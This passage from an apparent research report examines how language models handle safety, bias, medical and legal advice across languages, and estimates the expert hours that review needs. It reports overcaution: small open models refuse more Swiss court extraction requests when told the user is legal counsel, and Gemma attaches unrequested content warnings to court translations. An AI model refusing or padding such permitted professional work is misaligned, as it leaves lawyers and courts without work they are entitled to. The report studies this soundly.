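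ADL is an advocacy group and has reasons to present such a gap starkly. The title of its press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), overstates the findings, which were that Persian answers often hedged and in several cases missed the antisemitism entirely. ADL did publish a frank list of limitations and its prompts, so other researchers can repeat the test and count the results.

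### Caste, and ordinary questions in Hausa

Models can show caste prejudice even in response to harmless requests. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing such bias in language models, reports that DeepSeek V3 strongly favoured dominant castes, such as Brahmins and Banias, and under-represented marginalised groups, such as Valmikis and Chamars. GPT-4o also favoured higher castes. In one example, a model asked to fill in the missing word in a sentence about someone riding a horse in a ritual chose "Dalit". The researchers consider this biased because it presents a Dalit on horseback as a challenge to upper-caste norms.

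A refusal would not be appropriate here, because the task was only to complete a sentence. People need to know something about Indian society to see what is wrong with the answer or to write a test for it. *Lost in Translation* (2026), an audit of stereotype tests that shares only its main title with the ADL report, needed 21 new test items on caste, tribe and labour migration. The researchers wrote them, Claude Opus 5.5 corrected the grammar, and a native speaker checked them only in Hindi.

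A standard safety test may reveal little about how a model behaves in one language. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a near-zero unsafe-response rate because it refused requests broadly, yet Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study of the model in Hausa that found toxic product recommendations and culturally inappropriate content that could amplify hate speech. A model can be extremely cautious about familiar dangerous requests and still give harmful answers to questions the test doesn't include.

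### Recognising a harm and discovering it

Somebody has to notice a local harm before training can prevent it, but after that a modest amount of data seems to help a lot. Aakanksha and colleagues started with 50 local prompts per language and cut harmful answers to local prompts by 71%, as judged by GPT-4. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes another experiment, in which training a model on local annotators' preferences substantially reduced culturally harmful answers and often improved the model's question answering.

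Much of this work doesn't need a native speaker at every step. If someone explains in English who the Badjao are and why the question about their schooling is harmful, a model can write variations of the question and translate them. It can also apply the explanation to a similar question about another excluded group.

Finding culture-specific harms is harder to automate, because a developer who has never heard of the Badjao won't think to request examples about them. AI models can suggest candidates, as they did for the cultural cards, but they depend on what people have already written, and people have probably written least about the communities that outsiders know least. Slurs and conspiracy theories also change, so someone has to repeat the search. Aakanksha and colleagues point out that their dataset is fixed while harmful content keeps evolving.

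The Aya data can't show how often native speakers find entirely new kinds of harm. The writers worked from nine categories, so their local prompts are mostly new cases of known harms, such as hate speech about an unfamiliar group. Asking them to also report harms outside those categories would have tested this more directly.

### Advice that assumes a different culture

An answer can suit a culture badly without being harmful. In *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (The Jakarta Post, 2026), the anthropologist Gareth Barkin describes a friend in Indonesia who received advice in Indonesian from a chatbot that put individual autonomy ahead of consensus and family harmony. According to a version of the article in Asia Times, the chatbot was ChatGPT and the advice was about a family dispute. One suggestion was to consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect the friend's boundaries.

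The exchange prompted a study that Barkin published in the *International Review of Modern Sociology*. His employer, the University of Puget Sound, gives its title as *Epistemological Persistence in Multilingual AI*. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about education, responsibility and well-being in English and Indonesian, and about Indonesian terms that are hard to translate.

One of the terms was *malu*, which dictionaries often translate as "shame". Anthropologists describe it as closer to a shared awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition, but all three treated *malu* as a private emotion when he used the word in a scenario without asking what it meant. A typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

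The models therefore didn't apply their knowledge of *malu* in their advice, much as they often didn't apply their knowledge of antisemitism in their Persian answers. Barkin's articles for general readers give examples without counts, so they don't show how often this happens.

He blames training data drawn mostly from English-language sources in the United States, and cites research suggesting that models reason in English before translating the result. The influence of the data is plausible, since Barkin notes that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing in a workplace disagreement, while Western models recommend a direct, private correction. The claim about reasoning in English is less certain, because models trained without any English also share internal features across languages.

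Models may also assume a particular place when they answer factual questions. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues assembled 2,156 questions in 12 languages about things that vary by place, such as laws, dates and measurements. The questions don't indicate a place, so the answers reveal which one a model assumes. A question of this kind might ask in Spanish for the legal driving age, which differs between Mexico and Spain.

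Safety training isn't the right remedy for any of this. A refusal would leave Barkin's friend without advice, and the original answer would not raise the unsafe-response rate. A better model would ask about the family or describe more than one way to handle the dispute. Indonesian reviewers could point out the hidden assumption, but they would not all agree on the best advice.

### When the local norm is unjust

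Deferring to local judgment has a serious drawback because local norms can be unjust. Advice to put family harmony first might keep a woman from leaving a violent husband, and the "Western" answer could be better for her. The prejudice behind the sentence about the horse is also local, but many Indians reject it, and India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950.

Native speakers may also overlook a prejudice because it is familiar. ADL warns that Persian-speaking annotators could miss the insult in "Jewlike", since the word is an ordinary part of the language, while an English speaker sees the insult at once. This is the reverse of the Badjao prompt, where the outsider misses the harm.

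Outside standards are not neutral either. ADL acknowledges that it applied a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, and that reasonable people will disagree about where a cultural norm becomes a harmful trope. Native Persian speakers from Iran reviewed its prompts and findings, and ADL says it doesn't want developers to police ordinary Persian usage.

Much of this conflict eases if developers ask local reviewers what a phrase means and whom it hurts, but don't leave them to decide whether the hurt is acceptable. Someone who knows Philippine society has to explain the question about the Badjao, but the principle that no group should be kept out of school doesn't depend on how many Filipinos agree with it.

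Speaking the language is also not enough to make someone a suitable reviewer. A Filipino from Manila may know little about the Badjao, and an upper-caste Hindi speaker may see nothing wrong with the sentence about the horse. Developers therefore need reviewers from the groups that a model might harm, and a way to preserve their objections when combining labels. If three native speakers label an answer and the majority decides, as in TukaBench, two can outvote the only one from the group that the answer insults.

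## Does a model that is safe in another language also give correct professional advice in it?

A model that is safe in another language may still give wrong professional advice in it, because refusing takes much less knowledge than advising. A model only has to recognise that a request is dangerous to refuse the person who asks in Swahili how to poison a relative. To help the mother in Mombasa, it needs to know the right dose for her child's weight, the strength of the syrup sold near her and the Swahili way of telling the time. Some of those facts may appear only in Kenyan sources, and English safety training would not supply them.

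The strongest models of 2026 lose only a few points of accuracy on general medical questions in languages with less text. They are weaker on facts recorded mainly in local sources, and when a question doesn't name a country, they tend to infer one from the language. Open models lose much more accuracy, and some refuse legitimate legal work in one language that they accept in another.

### Medical questions in nine languages

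For *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 English medical questions into eight languages by machine, and two medical experts checked and corrected each translation. Of the questions, 600 had a fixed answer, such as a multiple-choice option. The other 400 called for a written reply, which GPT-5.5 graded from 1 to 5 on completeness, safety and three other criteria. Fourteen models answered the fixed-answer questions, and ten of them also wrote replies.

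| Language | Accuracy lost compared with English, fixed-answer questions | Written replies that scored below 3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | none | 10.3% |
| German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese | 2.1 to 6.5 points | 17.4% |
| Thai | 5.9 points | 22.8% |
| Swahili | 15.4 points | 47.2% |
| Zulu | 28.9 points | 59.7% |

Chen and colleagues found that four proprietary models rarely refused to answer, with the highest refusal rate being 2.0%, for GPT-4o in Zulu. But the replies often had problems that a count of refusals would do little to reveal. In Swahili, half of the replies used medical terms badly, 17.0% slipped into another language, and 16.6% got a low safety score. All three figures were higher in Zulu.

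Models varied widely around these averages. Five proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, each averaged between 79% and 84% on the fixed-answer questions in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their accuracy in the other six languages. None of the nine open models, three of which were built for medicine, averaged more than 60% in those languages. In written replies, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher in the three lower-resource languages (4.35) than in the other six (4.31).

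The gap has therefore nearly closed for the best proprietary models, though the figures probably understate it slightly. Thai raises the lower-resource average. If a model with a gap of 5.5 points lost nothing in Thai, it must have lost an average of about 8 points in Swahili and Zulu. The written replies were graded by GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.4. Doctors checked those grades only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, so no clinician has confirmed that GPT-5.4's Zulu replies are as good as its English ones.

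Translation quality also affects the scores. When the experts' corrected versions replaced the machine translations, scores changed by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, some up and some down. These changes are partly chance, since each test had only 75 or 150 questions, but they are as large as the gap that remains for the best models.

*HealMed* counts the same answer as correct in every language. Its sources include Spanish, American and Chinese medical exams and questions that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine. None of its 23 medical experts lists a workplace in Africa. This design is a good test of whether general medical knowledge carries over to other languages, but it can't show whether advice in Swahili suits a Kenyan clinic.

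Even choosing the right terms takes professional knowledge. A Thai clinician told the team that doctors in Thailand keep many English terms because no authoritative Thai version exists, and that spelling a long chemical name in Thai letters can make it harder to recognise. A Japanese clinician preferred Japanese terms, except for tests such as CT scans and blood counts. A reviewer who knew Thai but not Thai medicine might mark the English terms as mistakes.

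Wrong terms can make advice dangerous. Digital Trends, a technology news site, reports that machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The site took both examples from the publication Rest of World and names neither the original study nor the translation system. The examples show how serious such errors can be, but not how often they occur or whether current models still make them.

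### Facts recorded mainly in local sources

A model may answer a question wrong in Swahili because it handles the language poorly or because it lacks the fact. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries in 91 languages. The questions come from school and university exams, professional certifications and licence tests. GPT-5.5 sorted them by kind of fact and translated each one into English, so that every model could answer it in both the original language and English.

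| Kind of fact | Gemini 3.5 Flash, original language | Gemini 3.5 Flash, English | Llama 3.1 70B, original language | Llama 3.1 70B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere, such as a physical law | 81.1% | 75.5% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Different in each country, such as prescription rules | 77.7% | 69.7% | 55.1% | 58.8% |
| Local but widely documented, such as a major historical event | 86.4% | 81.7% | 65.4% | 73.0% |
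| Recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk practices | 75.2% | 63.3% | 45.3% | 45.6% |

English raised Llama's score by ten points on facts that are the same everywhere, so the model had learned many answers that it couldn't give in the original language. English made no difference on facts recorded mainly in local sources because Llama hadn't learned them, and better language skills alone wouldn't fix that.

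Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did better in the original language than in English translation on every kind of question. This could be because the original wording shows which country a question is about, or because translation loses local terms that the model would have recognised. In either case, an English-speaking reviewer who tests these models in English will underrate the answers they can give a local user.

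Proprietary models are still weak on local facts. Across the four that Romanou and colleagues tested, accuracy was 14.5 points lower on facts recorded mainly in local sources than on widely documented local facts. Gemini, the most accurate of the four, got about a quarter of the locally recorded facts wrong. GPT-5.5 sorted the facts into these two groups, and people agreed with its labels only 76% of the time. The results are also averages over 91 languages, so they are a poor guide to accuracy in any one of them.

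### Fluent answers under the wrong country's law

Most legal facts vary by country, and the language of a question doesn't reliably show which country's rules apply. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance and discrimination, with no clues to the country. They gave each prompt to seven American and Chinese models in English and in Mandarin, under three system prompts. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers used.

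When the system prompt required a single answer, the models used American rules for 74.5% of the English questions and Chinese rules for 53.3% of the Chinese ones. All seven models showed this tendency, regardless of where their developers were based. Without that requirement, many answers compared several countries or stayed general, but the tendency remained.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each answered 180 questions in Chinese, and neither based any answer on American rules alone. A Chinese-speaking cleaner in California who asks about unemployment insurance without naming the state may therefore get a fluent account of rules that don't apply to her. The prompts were bare phrases, though, and a real user might mention where she lives. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user lives or say at the start which country its answer covers.

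Safety testers have had the same problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes in which one team used Cantonese prompts but judged the answers by the law that applies to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so it would not have been wrong for a model to help.

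Models do much better when the question names the jurisdiction. For *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral cases, and legal reviewers confirmed the outcome of each under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent or later approval.

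On questions about one named jurisdiction, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right outcome at least 98% of the time. These scores are high partly because Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three other models agreed on the answer and cited the right sources.

The same models did worse when they had to match three outcomes to the three jurisdictions. Claude got all three right 86.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 43.7% and Gemini 40.5%. When GPT-5.6 failed, it usually got all three wrong. Swapping two countries would still leave the third one right, so the answer format may account for some of these failures.

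The three models had trouble citing the right laws even on the easier questions, scoring between 46 and 61 on a scale where 100 means that the cited laws match the reference list exactly. These errors matter because a lawyer checking an answer would start from the citations.

A tester could ask about Californian law in both English and Chinese, then do the same for Chinese law, to tell whether a model gets an answer wrong because of the language or because it doesn't know the rule. Wang and Suresh changed only the language, while *Place Matters* (2025) changes only the place, with English questions set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

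Differences in exam scores between languages can reflect differences in subject matter. *LEXam* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini scored 75.2% on English law-exam questions with four options and 64.9% on German ones. With 32 options, it scored 49.6% and 27.6%. But its English scores are identical to its scores on interdisciplinary questions, so the English questions may have covered easier subjects.

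Checking everything in English doesn't solve the problem either, because the binding text is often in another language. Switzerland publishes English versions of its federal laws, but they have no legal force. Lawyers who worked on *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), a test of legal translation, say they are sometimes less precise than the German, French and Italian texts.

### Models that refuse to help lawyers

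Confidentiality rules can keep courts from using the strongest models and push them towards small ones that run on their own computers. Criminal cases are also full of the subjects that safety training teaches models to refuse. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. They did this in English, French and German, once without any introduction and once with a sentence saying that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court. The table gives the share of requests that two of the models refused.

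| Model | Introduction | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 18.8% | 12.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | legal counsel | 69.0% | 23.4% | 28.5% |
| Apertus 8B | none | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Apertus 8B | legal counsel | 3.9% | 19.3% | 2.5% |

The other two models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3 8B, refused no more than 0.5% of requests in any language, so small models don't have to behave this way. In Llama and Apertus, a statement that should have made the request look more legitimate led to more refusals. The effect was largest in English for Llama and in French for Apertus. Kucherenko and colleagues don't establish the cause, but they think safety training has affected the languages unevenly.

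Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, tested five open models, most of them larger, on 100 passages from the same court's rulings, chosen for their severe content. Llama 3.3 70B refused 13.6% of requests to translate into French but only 1.9% of requests to translate into German. The smaller Llama in the other study, when prompted without an introduction, refused more often in German than in French. The tasks differed, but a court can't predict how often a model will refuse requests from its French-speaking staff from how often it refuses those from its German-speaking staff. As in the Stanford tests, the same request sometimes failed on one attempt and succeeded on the next.

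Some models translated the text but added a warning about its content. Google's Gemma 4 31B almost never refused, but it attached such warnings to 41.2% of its English translations and 20% to 24% of those in the other three languages. Refusal rates and unsafe-response rates do not include these warnings, although a court needs a translation that adds nothing to the original.

Refusals are easy to detect. Three AI judges agreed almost perfectly on which replies were refusals (Fleiss' kappa of 0.98), and a French speaker with no legal training could recognise one too. But only someone who knows the law can tell whether a French summary of a ruling is correct.

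### What an English-speaking expert can check

Medicine offers the best case for relying on English-speaking experts, since paracetamol lowers a fever in the same way in every country. The best models' small gaps in *HealMed* support this view, and even national guidelines overlap a good deal. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compares the osteoporosis guidelines of the United States and German-speaking countries. Both aim to find patients with a high risk of fractures, but American doctors combine bone density with a calculator that uses about ten variables, while the German-language guideline uses a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, sex and age.

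Professionals disagree about how much medical advice should vary. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture of the language. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany preferred the same answer, compared with 43% in the United States. The survey didn't include the option of adapting the answer to where the patient lives. A question in Spanish may come from Madrid or from rural Mexico, so adapting to the language can mislead a patient as badly as not adapting at all.

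Grading rules based on conditions in one country can also penalise advice that is correct in another. Bui and colleagues describe a study of a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health in local languages. The researchers graded it with HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, for which physicians wrote the scoring rules. The chatbot lost points for dietary advice suited to India because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, and for breastfeeding advice that left out American federal law. A developer who trained a reward model on such grades would teach the chatbot to drop advice that was right for its users.

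Suppose the mother's child weighs 12 kg, the syrup is paracetamol, and a model replies to her in Swahili with six pieces of advice.

| Part of the reply | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Give 15 mg per kilogram, here 180 mg, no more than four times in 24 hours | Any doctor or pharmacist, in English |
| Go to a clinic at once if the child has a convulsion, can't drink or is hard to wake | Any doctor, in English |
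| Measure 7.5 ml of the syrup, which has 120 mg in every 5 ml | Anyone can check the arithmetic, but only someone who knows the products on sale can check the strength |
| Have the child tested for malaria | Someone who knows Kenyan treatment protocols |
| Go to a particular clinic at night, or call a particular number | Someone who knows Mombasa |
| Give the doses at the stated hours | Someone who reads Swahili |

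Good general advice can remove some of the need for local facts. Paracetamol syrup comes in more than one strength, and if hers had 250 mg per 5 ml, the same 7.5 ml would contain 375 mg, about twice the right dose. Starting the reply with a question about the strength printed on the bottle avoids this mistake, even if nobody involved knows what pharmacies in Mombasa sell. An English-speaking pharmacist can require that question in every language. But local facts are still needed for information that isn't on the bottle, such as a malaria protocol or a clinic's opening hours.

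The person who checks the local facts doesn't always have to read the Swahili reply. English is an official language in Kenya, so a Kenyan doctor could check the advice about malaria and the clinic from an English translation. The hours are an exception, because translating the reply back into English can hide a mistake like *saa nane*.

In law, much less of the answer is the same everywhere. An English-speaking lawyer could check that a reply about the teenager's membership asks for the buyer's age and country, but whether the contract stands depends on Chinese, Californian or German law.

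Local facts also need checking more often. A drug's dose per kilogram rarely changes, so a doctor's approval of it can stand for years. Treatment protocols, clinic phone numbers and statutes can change at any time, so an answer that a local expert approved last year may now be wrong.

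## Which tasks still need in-language experts, and how many hours do they take?

Developers still need in-language experts to find local harms, check professional facts and audit AI judges. Machine translation and transfer from English can do most of the answer comparisons, which take up most of the hours. On rough assumptions, reviewers in one language would spend 3,300 hours if they did everything, and 800 if transfer took over the comparisons.

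| Job | What transfer, translation or AI can do | What people do if the language has plenty of text | What people do if it has little text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing training examples | Draft and translate them | Spot-check them | Correct most of them |
| Comparing answers | Most of it, for general questions | Judge tone and local fit | Judge tone, local fit and basic fluency |
| Finding new harms | Write variations on a known harm | Find the harm | Find the harm |
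| Grading tests | Grade every answer once | Regrade a sample for each new model | Grade most answers |
| Checking professional facts | Apply grading rules that experts wrote | Write and update the rules for each country | The same, and check the wording of answers |

### Writing examples and comparing answers

Developers no longer need people to write examples from scratch to teach a model to refuse widely recognised harms, since about 800 translated pairs were enough in earlier experiments. People edit translated examples instead. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *AfriGuard* for ten African languages, including Twi, Hausa, Yoruba and Wolof. For each language, xAI's Grok 3 wrote about 500 short scenarios in English, two harmful and two harmless requests for each scenario, and an answer to every request. Google's software translated the material, then native speakers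 corrected the wording and checked that harmful requests were still harmful and refusals were still refusals.

Fine-tuning on this kind of data made a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the African languages. Its F1 score, which drops when a model misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones, rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. A second model given the same training improved mainly on English requests. The team also trained on a larger dataset that native speakers had not checked, so the results don't show how much the corrections contributed.

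Experts are harder to replace at comparing answers when models write the language badly. An AI judge in the same study rated the language of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers at 99.0 out of 100 in English and 86.2 in the African languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 74.1 and 8.4. The judge may misread some of these languages, but grading error is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as Llama's. English preference pairs can't close that gap, so people who read Wolof, for example, would have to choose between the model's answers.

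English pairs also miss some of what makes an answer good in a language with more text. *Pak3H* (2026), a test in Urdu, attributes a safety gap partly to Urdu's levels of formality and to harms involving sectarian or clan loyalties, both of which English-centred preference data does not cover. An Urdu speaker could judge formality and these harms in a few hundred well-chosen pairs, without also judging which of two answers about photosynthesis is clearer.

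A quick audit of machine-made pairs can miss problems. NASK, the Polish research institute behind RefusEU, reports 100% accuracy in a manual check of 1,200 pairs, but the same check found many German pairs in which both answers were harmless.

### Finding new harms

Models can suggest harms for people to check. Azime and colleagues started with ten categories of harm, taken from an existing English benchmark, the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and meetings with two experts on AI governance in Africa. They used Grok to write scenarios because other models knew too little about recent events in particular countries or refused to write about sensitive ones. Three native speakers from each country then rated whether the scenarios were realistic and culturally authentic. This is an efficient way to get more examples in these categories, but reviewers can only approve or reject what the model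 proposes.

People who write tests about situations in their own country find different problems. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* adapted 172 of its 400 prompts from English tests and added 228 new ones, because the English tests did not adequately cover Nigerian situations such as political rumours on WhatsApp. The models did worst on stereotypes and discrimination, giving unsafe responses to 44% of these prompts in Nigerian Pidgin.

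Some harms are hard to see for anyone who hasn't experienced them. *DisaBench* (2026) has 175 prompts covering twelve categories of disability-related harm. Four people with various disabilities judged the answers and recognised harms such as pity, which general safety tests tend to miss. The paper argues that extending the test to another language would require redeveloping it with disabled people from that language community, since offensive terms differ between communities and change over time.

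*Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes the largest example of expert-led collection, a pilot that Google Research and Makerere University in Uganda ran with local researchers in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. They chose subjects that mattered in the region, such as maternal health and access to finance, then recruited nurses, teachers, lawyers, bankers and religious leaders and taught them how language models fail. These professionals used an Android app to write 8,091 queries in seven languages, designed to draw out harmful answers, and marked which social group each query concerned. The organisers trained 259 people, and 155 of them contributed queries, so a developer copying this method should expect some trainees not to contribute.

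Writing harmful requests can also distress the people who do it. Azime and colleagues had a model write the requests partly to reduce native speakers' repeated exposure to hate speech, self-harm and sexual content. This is a good reason to have people concentrate on harms that a model would miss, and to use software to produce variations on the others.

### Grading tests

AI judges can do most of the grading in many languages, but a small native-speaker check is still worth doing. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested this in five Indian languages, using Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, to mark each answer as a refusal or not. One native speaker per language reviewed 320 of its labels, and they agreed with Gemma almost perfectly in four of the languages.

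In Telugu, the native-speaking reviewer disagreed with 68 of Gemma's 320 labels (21%), and in every case Gemma had recorded a refusal where the reviewer saw the model comply. Agreement between Gemma and a second AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, had not dropped like this in any of the Indian languages. If the reviewer was right, both judges made the same mistake, making the models look safer than they were. Four prompts produced 46 of the disagreements, so the cause may be a few badly worded prompts or one reviewer's strict reading of them. A second Telugu speaker could settle this in an afternoon.

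The Urdu study found a smaller difference. Its harm classifier, trained mainly on English, agreed with human labels on 88% of 300 Urdu inputs and 92% of the matching English ones, a gap that could be due to chance. For languages with less text, Lemofouet and colleagues report that translating the text into English and classifying the translation usually works better than using a multilingual classifier.

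*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* concludes that AI judges cannot yet replace native speakers in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two raters per language scored the answers, and a third person settled disagreements, changing 341 scores. The raters agreed well (kappa of at least 0.64 on every measure). But the team didn't run an AI judge on the same answers, so its conclusion relies on earlier evidence that automated tools do badly in African languages. The Telugu result suggests that a developer shouldn't assume an AI judge will work or fail in a given language, and should have someone read a few hundred answers first.

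### Checking professional facts

A developer can save experts' time by having them write criteria for a good answer, then using a model to apply those criteria to each new version of its AI. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with 2,278 questions in 11 Indian languages and English. OpenAI worked with 261 experts, who wrote the questions and, for each one, an ideal answer, an English translation and a list of criteria with points. Other experts reviewed the work until they were satisfied. A model then checks which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points.

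The number of published IndQA questions understates the experts' work, because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time answered badly. IndQA covers culture more than professional advice. Its ten subjects include law and ethics but not medicine, and its experts include poets, an architect and a chess grandmaster.

The method would suit the mother's question about fever syrup. A Kenyan paediatrician could write criteria such as "asks for the strength on the bottle" and "follows the national malaria protocol", and a model could apply them to thousands of answers. But the criteria would catch only the mistakes the paediatrician anticipated, and a paediatrician writing in English might not think to require that times follow the Swahili clock. The model must also understand the Swahili answers, so native speakers still need to check its grading.

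Existing exams are a cheaper source of local knowledge. Romanou and colleagues paid contributors $0.50 to $0.70 for each question and answer, with a 5-cent bonus for extracting the questions from a document by hand. Local professionals had already written and checked many of these questions for licence tests. Exam scores can show that a model lacks local knowledge, but not that its advice is sound, because choosing the right option in an exam is easier than advising a patient.

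### How many people, and at what pay

Projects that asked people to write new material used about 22 people per language, while those that asked them to check or grade material used far fewer. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety filter for Southeast Asian languages, had two to ten annotators per language.

| Project | Task | People per language | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (IndQA) | Write questions and grading criteria | about 22 | about 190 per language |
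| *Amplify Initiative* | Write harmful or sensitive queries | about 22 | about 1,160 per language |
| Azime and colleagues | Check and label machine-written requests | 3, and a coordinator | about 2,000 per language |
| *SEA-Guard* | Review samples | 2 to 10 | 100 per person |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Grade answers | 2 | 720 per language |

Writers need varied knowledge, and each writes relatively few items. IndQA experts averaged nine questions each, and Amplify experts averaged 52 queries each. Graders need to read the same items so that their disagreements can be seen.

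Pay varies even more than staffing. SEA-Guard and *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a related test that hired 50 university students, both paid $18 an hour. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender, paid its annotators about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. An hour's pay in the first two projects was more than a day's pay in the third. When projects pay per item, hourly earnings also depend on speed. At $0.50 a question, a contributor who needs two minutes earns $15 an hour, and a careful one who needs ten minutes earns $3.

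### An estimate in hours

Hours are easier to compare than costs. For each job,

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{items} \times \text{minutes per item} \times \text{reviewers}}{60}$$

The figures in the next table are plausible assumptions for one language. The 50,000 pairs match the number of prompts in each training set that Dang and colleagues used. The 900 harm prompts match the number per language in the Aya red-teaming data, where Aakanksha and colleagues asked each writer to fill in a nine-question form and translate the prompt into English by hand. Ten minutes per prompt seems reasonable for that, plus another ten for a second person to check it. The 500 professional cases are a round number, with half an hour per case for each of two experts to study it and look up the local rules.

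| Job | Items | Minutes per item | Reviewers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | 50,000 pairs | 3 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Writing and checking harm prompts | 900 | 10 | 2 | 300 |
| Checking professional cases | 500 | 30 | 2 | 500 |
| Total | | | | 3,300 |

If transfer from English makes the comparisons unnecessary, the total falls by 76% to 800 hours. All the remaining work requires knowledge of the community or the profession. Split among 22 people, it comes to about 36 hours each, roughly one working week.

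The saving depends heavily on how many preference pairs the developer would otherwise have collected in each language. Dang and colleagues spread 50,000 prompts over one, five or 23 languages, which gives three numbers of pairs per language to try.

| Pairs per language without transfer | Hours comparing | Total hours | Share that transfer saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 3,300 | 76% |
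| 10,000 | 500 | 1,300 | 38% |
| 2,200 | 110 | 910 | 12% |

The last row is the realistic case for a developer that trains on many languages at once, because data in the other languages already provides some of the training that each language needs. Dropping native comparisons saves such a developer only 110 hours per language, so it may well decide to keep them. English oversight removes most of the need for local reviewers only if the alternative is a full-sized preference dataset in every language.

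The remaining 800 hours could also be too low. Professional facts vary by country, so that work should be estimated by country rather than by language. Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries, and 500 hours in each would come to 10,000. Doctors in different countries could share many of the cases, but lawyers far fewer. A high-resource language may therefore need more expert time than Twi, which is spoken mainly in Ghana.

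The estimate also leaves out grading, which has to be repeated for every new model. If three native speakers each spend two minutes per answer on 500 answers to audit an AI judge, the audit takes 50 hours per version, or 200 hours a year if the developer releases four versions. If the judge isn't reliable enough and they have to read 2,000 answers per version instead, grading takes 800 hours a year, as much as the harm prompts and professional cases combined.

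Machine drafting would reduce the time per harm prompt. The AfriGuard method would take 225 hours for 2,000 requests, or just under seven minutes per request, if three people each spent a minute on each of 500 scenarios and a minute labelling every request, and one person spent three minutes correcting each translation. That compares with 20 minutes for a request that one native speaker writes and another checks. A sensible plan would use native writers to find new harms and machine drafting to produce more prompts about them.

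### Community-led alignment

In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee argue that local communities should help define which answers are harmful, and treat multilingual safety as a question of fairness as well as technique. Their proposal has four parts:

- Test models in local languages, including the mixtures of languages that people use in everyday messages.
- Adjust only the small part of a model that matters most for harmful behaviour in each language, about 3% of its parameters, so that teams with little computing power can do it.
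- Replace general-purpose filters with preference data that community members supply.
- Repeat the tests in low-resource languages whenever a developer changes a model's safeguards or corrects its facts.

In some experiments, the unsafe-response rate rose from about 9% in English to about 69% when requests mixed languages. In others, factual corrections made in English often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada, which tests of refusals would not detect. Small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard toxicity measures gave answers that local annotators found insensitive or harmful.

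The proposal is a short position paper and gives no staffing or cost figures. At 800 hours per language, 200 languages would take 160,000 hours. Even at $100 an hour, that is $16 million, which a large developer could afford but a university team could not. Recruitment is the harder problem, since 22 people per language would mean 4,400 people. The Yoruba study had trouble finding enough qualified annotators in a language with about 42 million speakers.

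Communities also contain disagreements and prejudices. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) warns that annotators who misread a dialect as toxic also overlook abuse aimed at its speakers. It recommends that test-makers publish who labelled the data, their relationship to the community and how they resolved disagreements. Publishing these details makes participation easier to scrutinise but leaves open the question of who speaks for the community.

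### Cheap transfer

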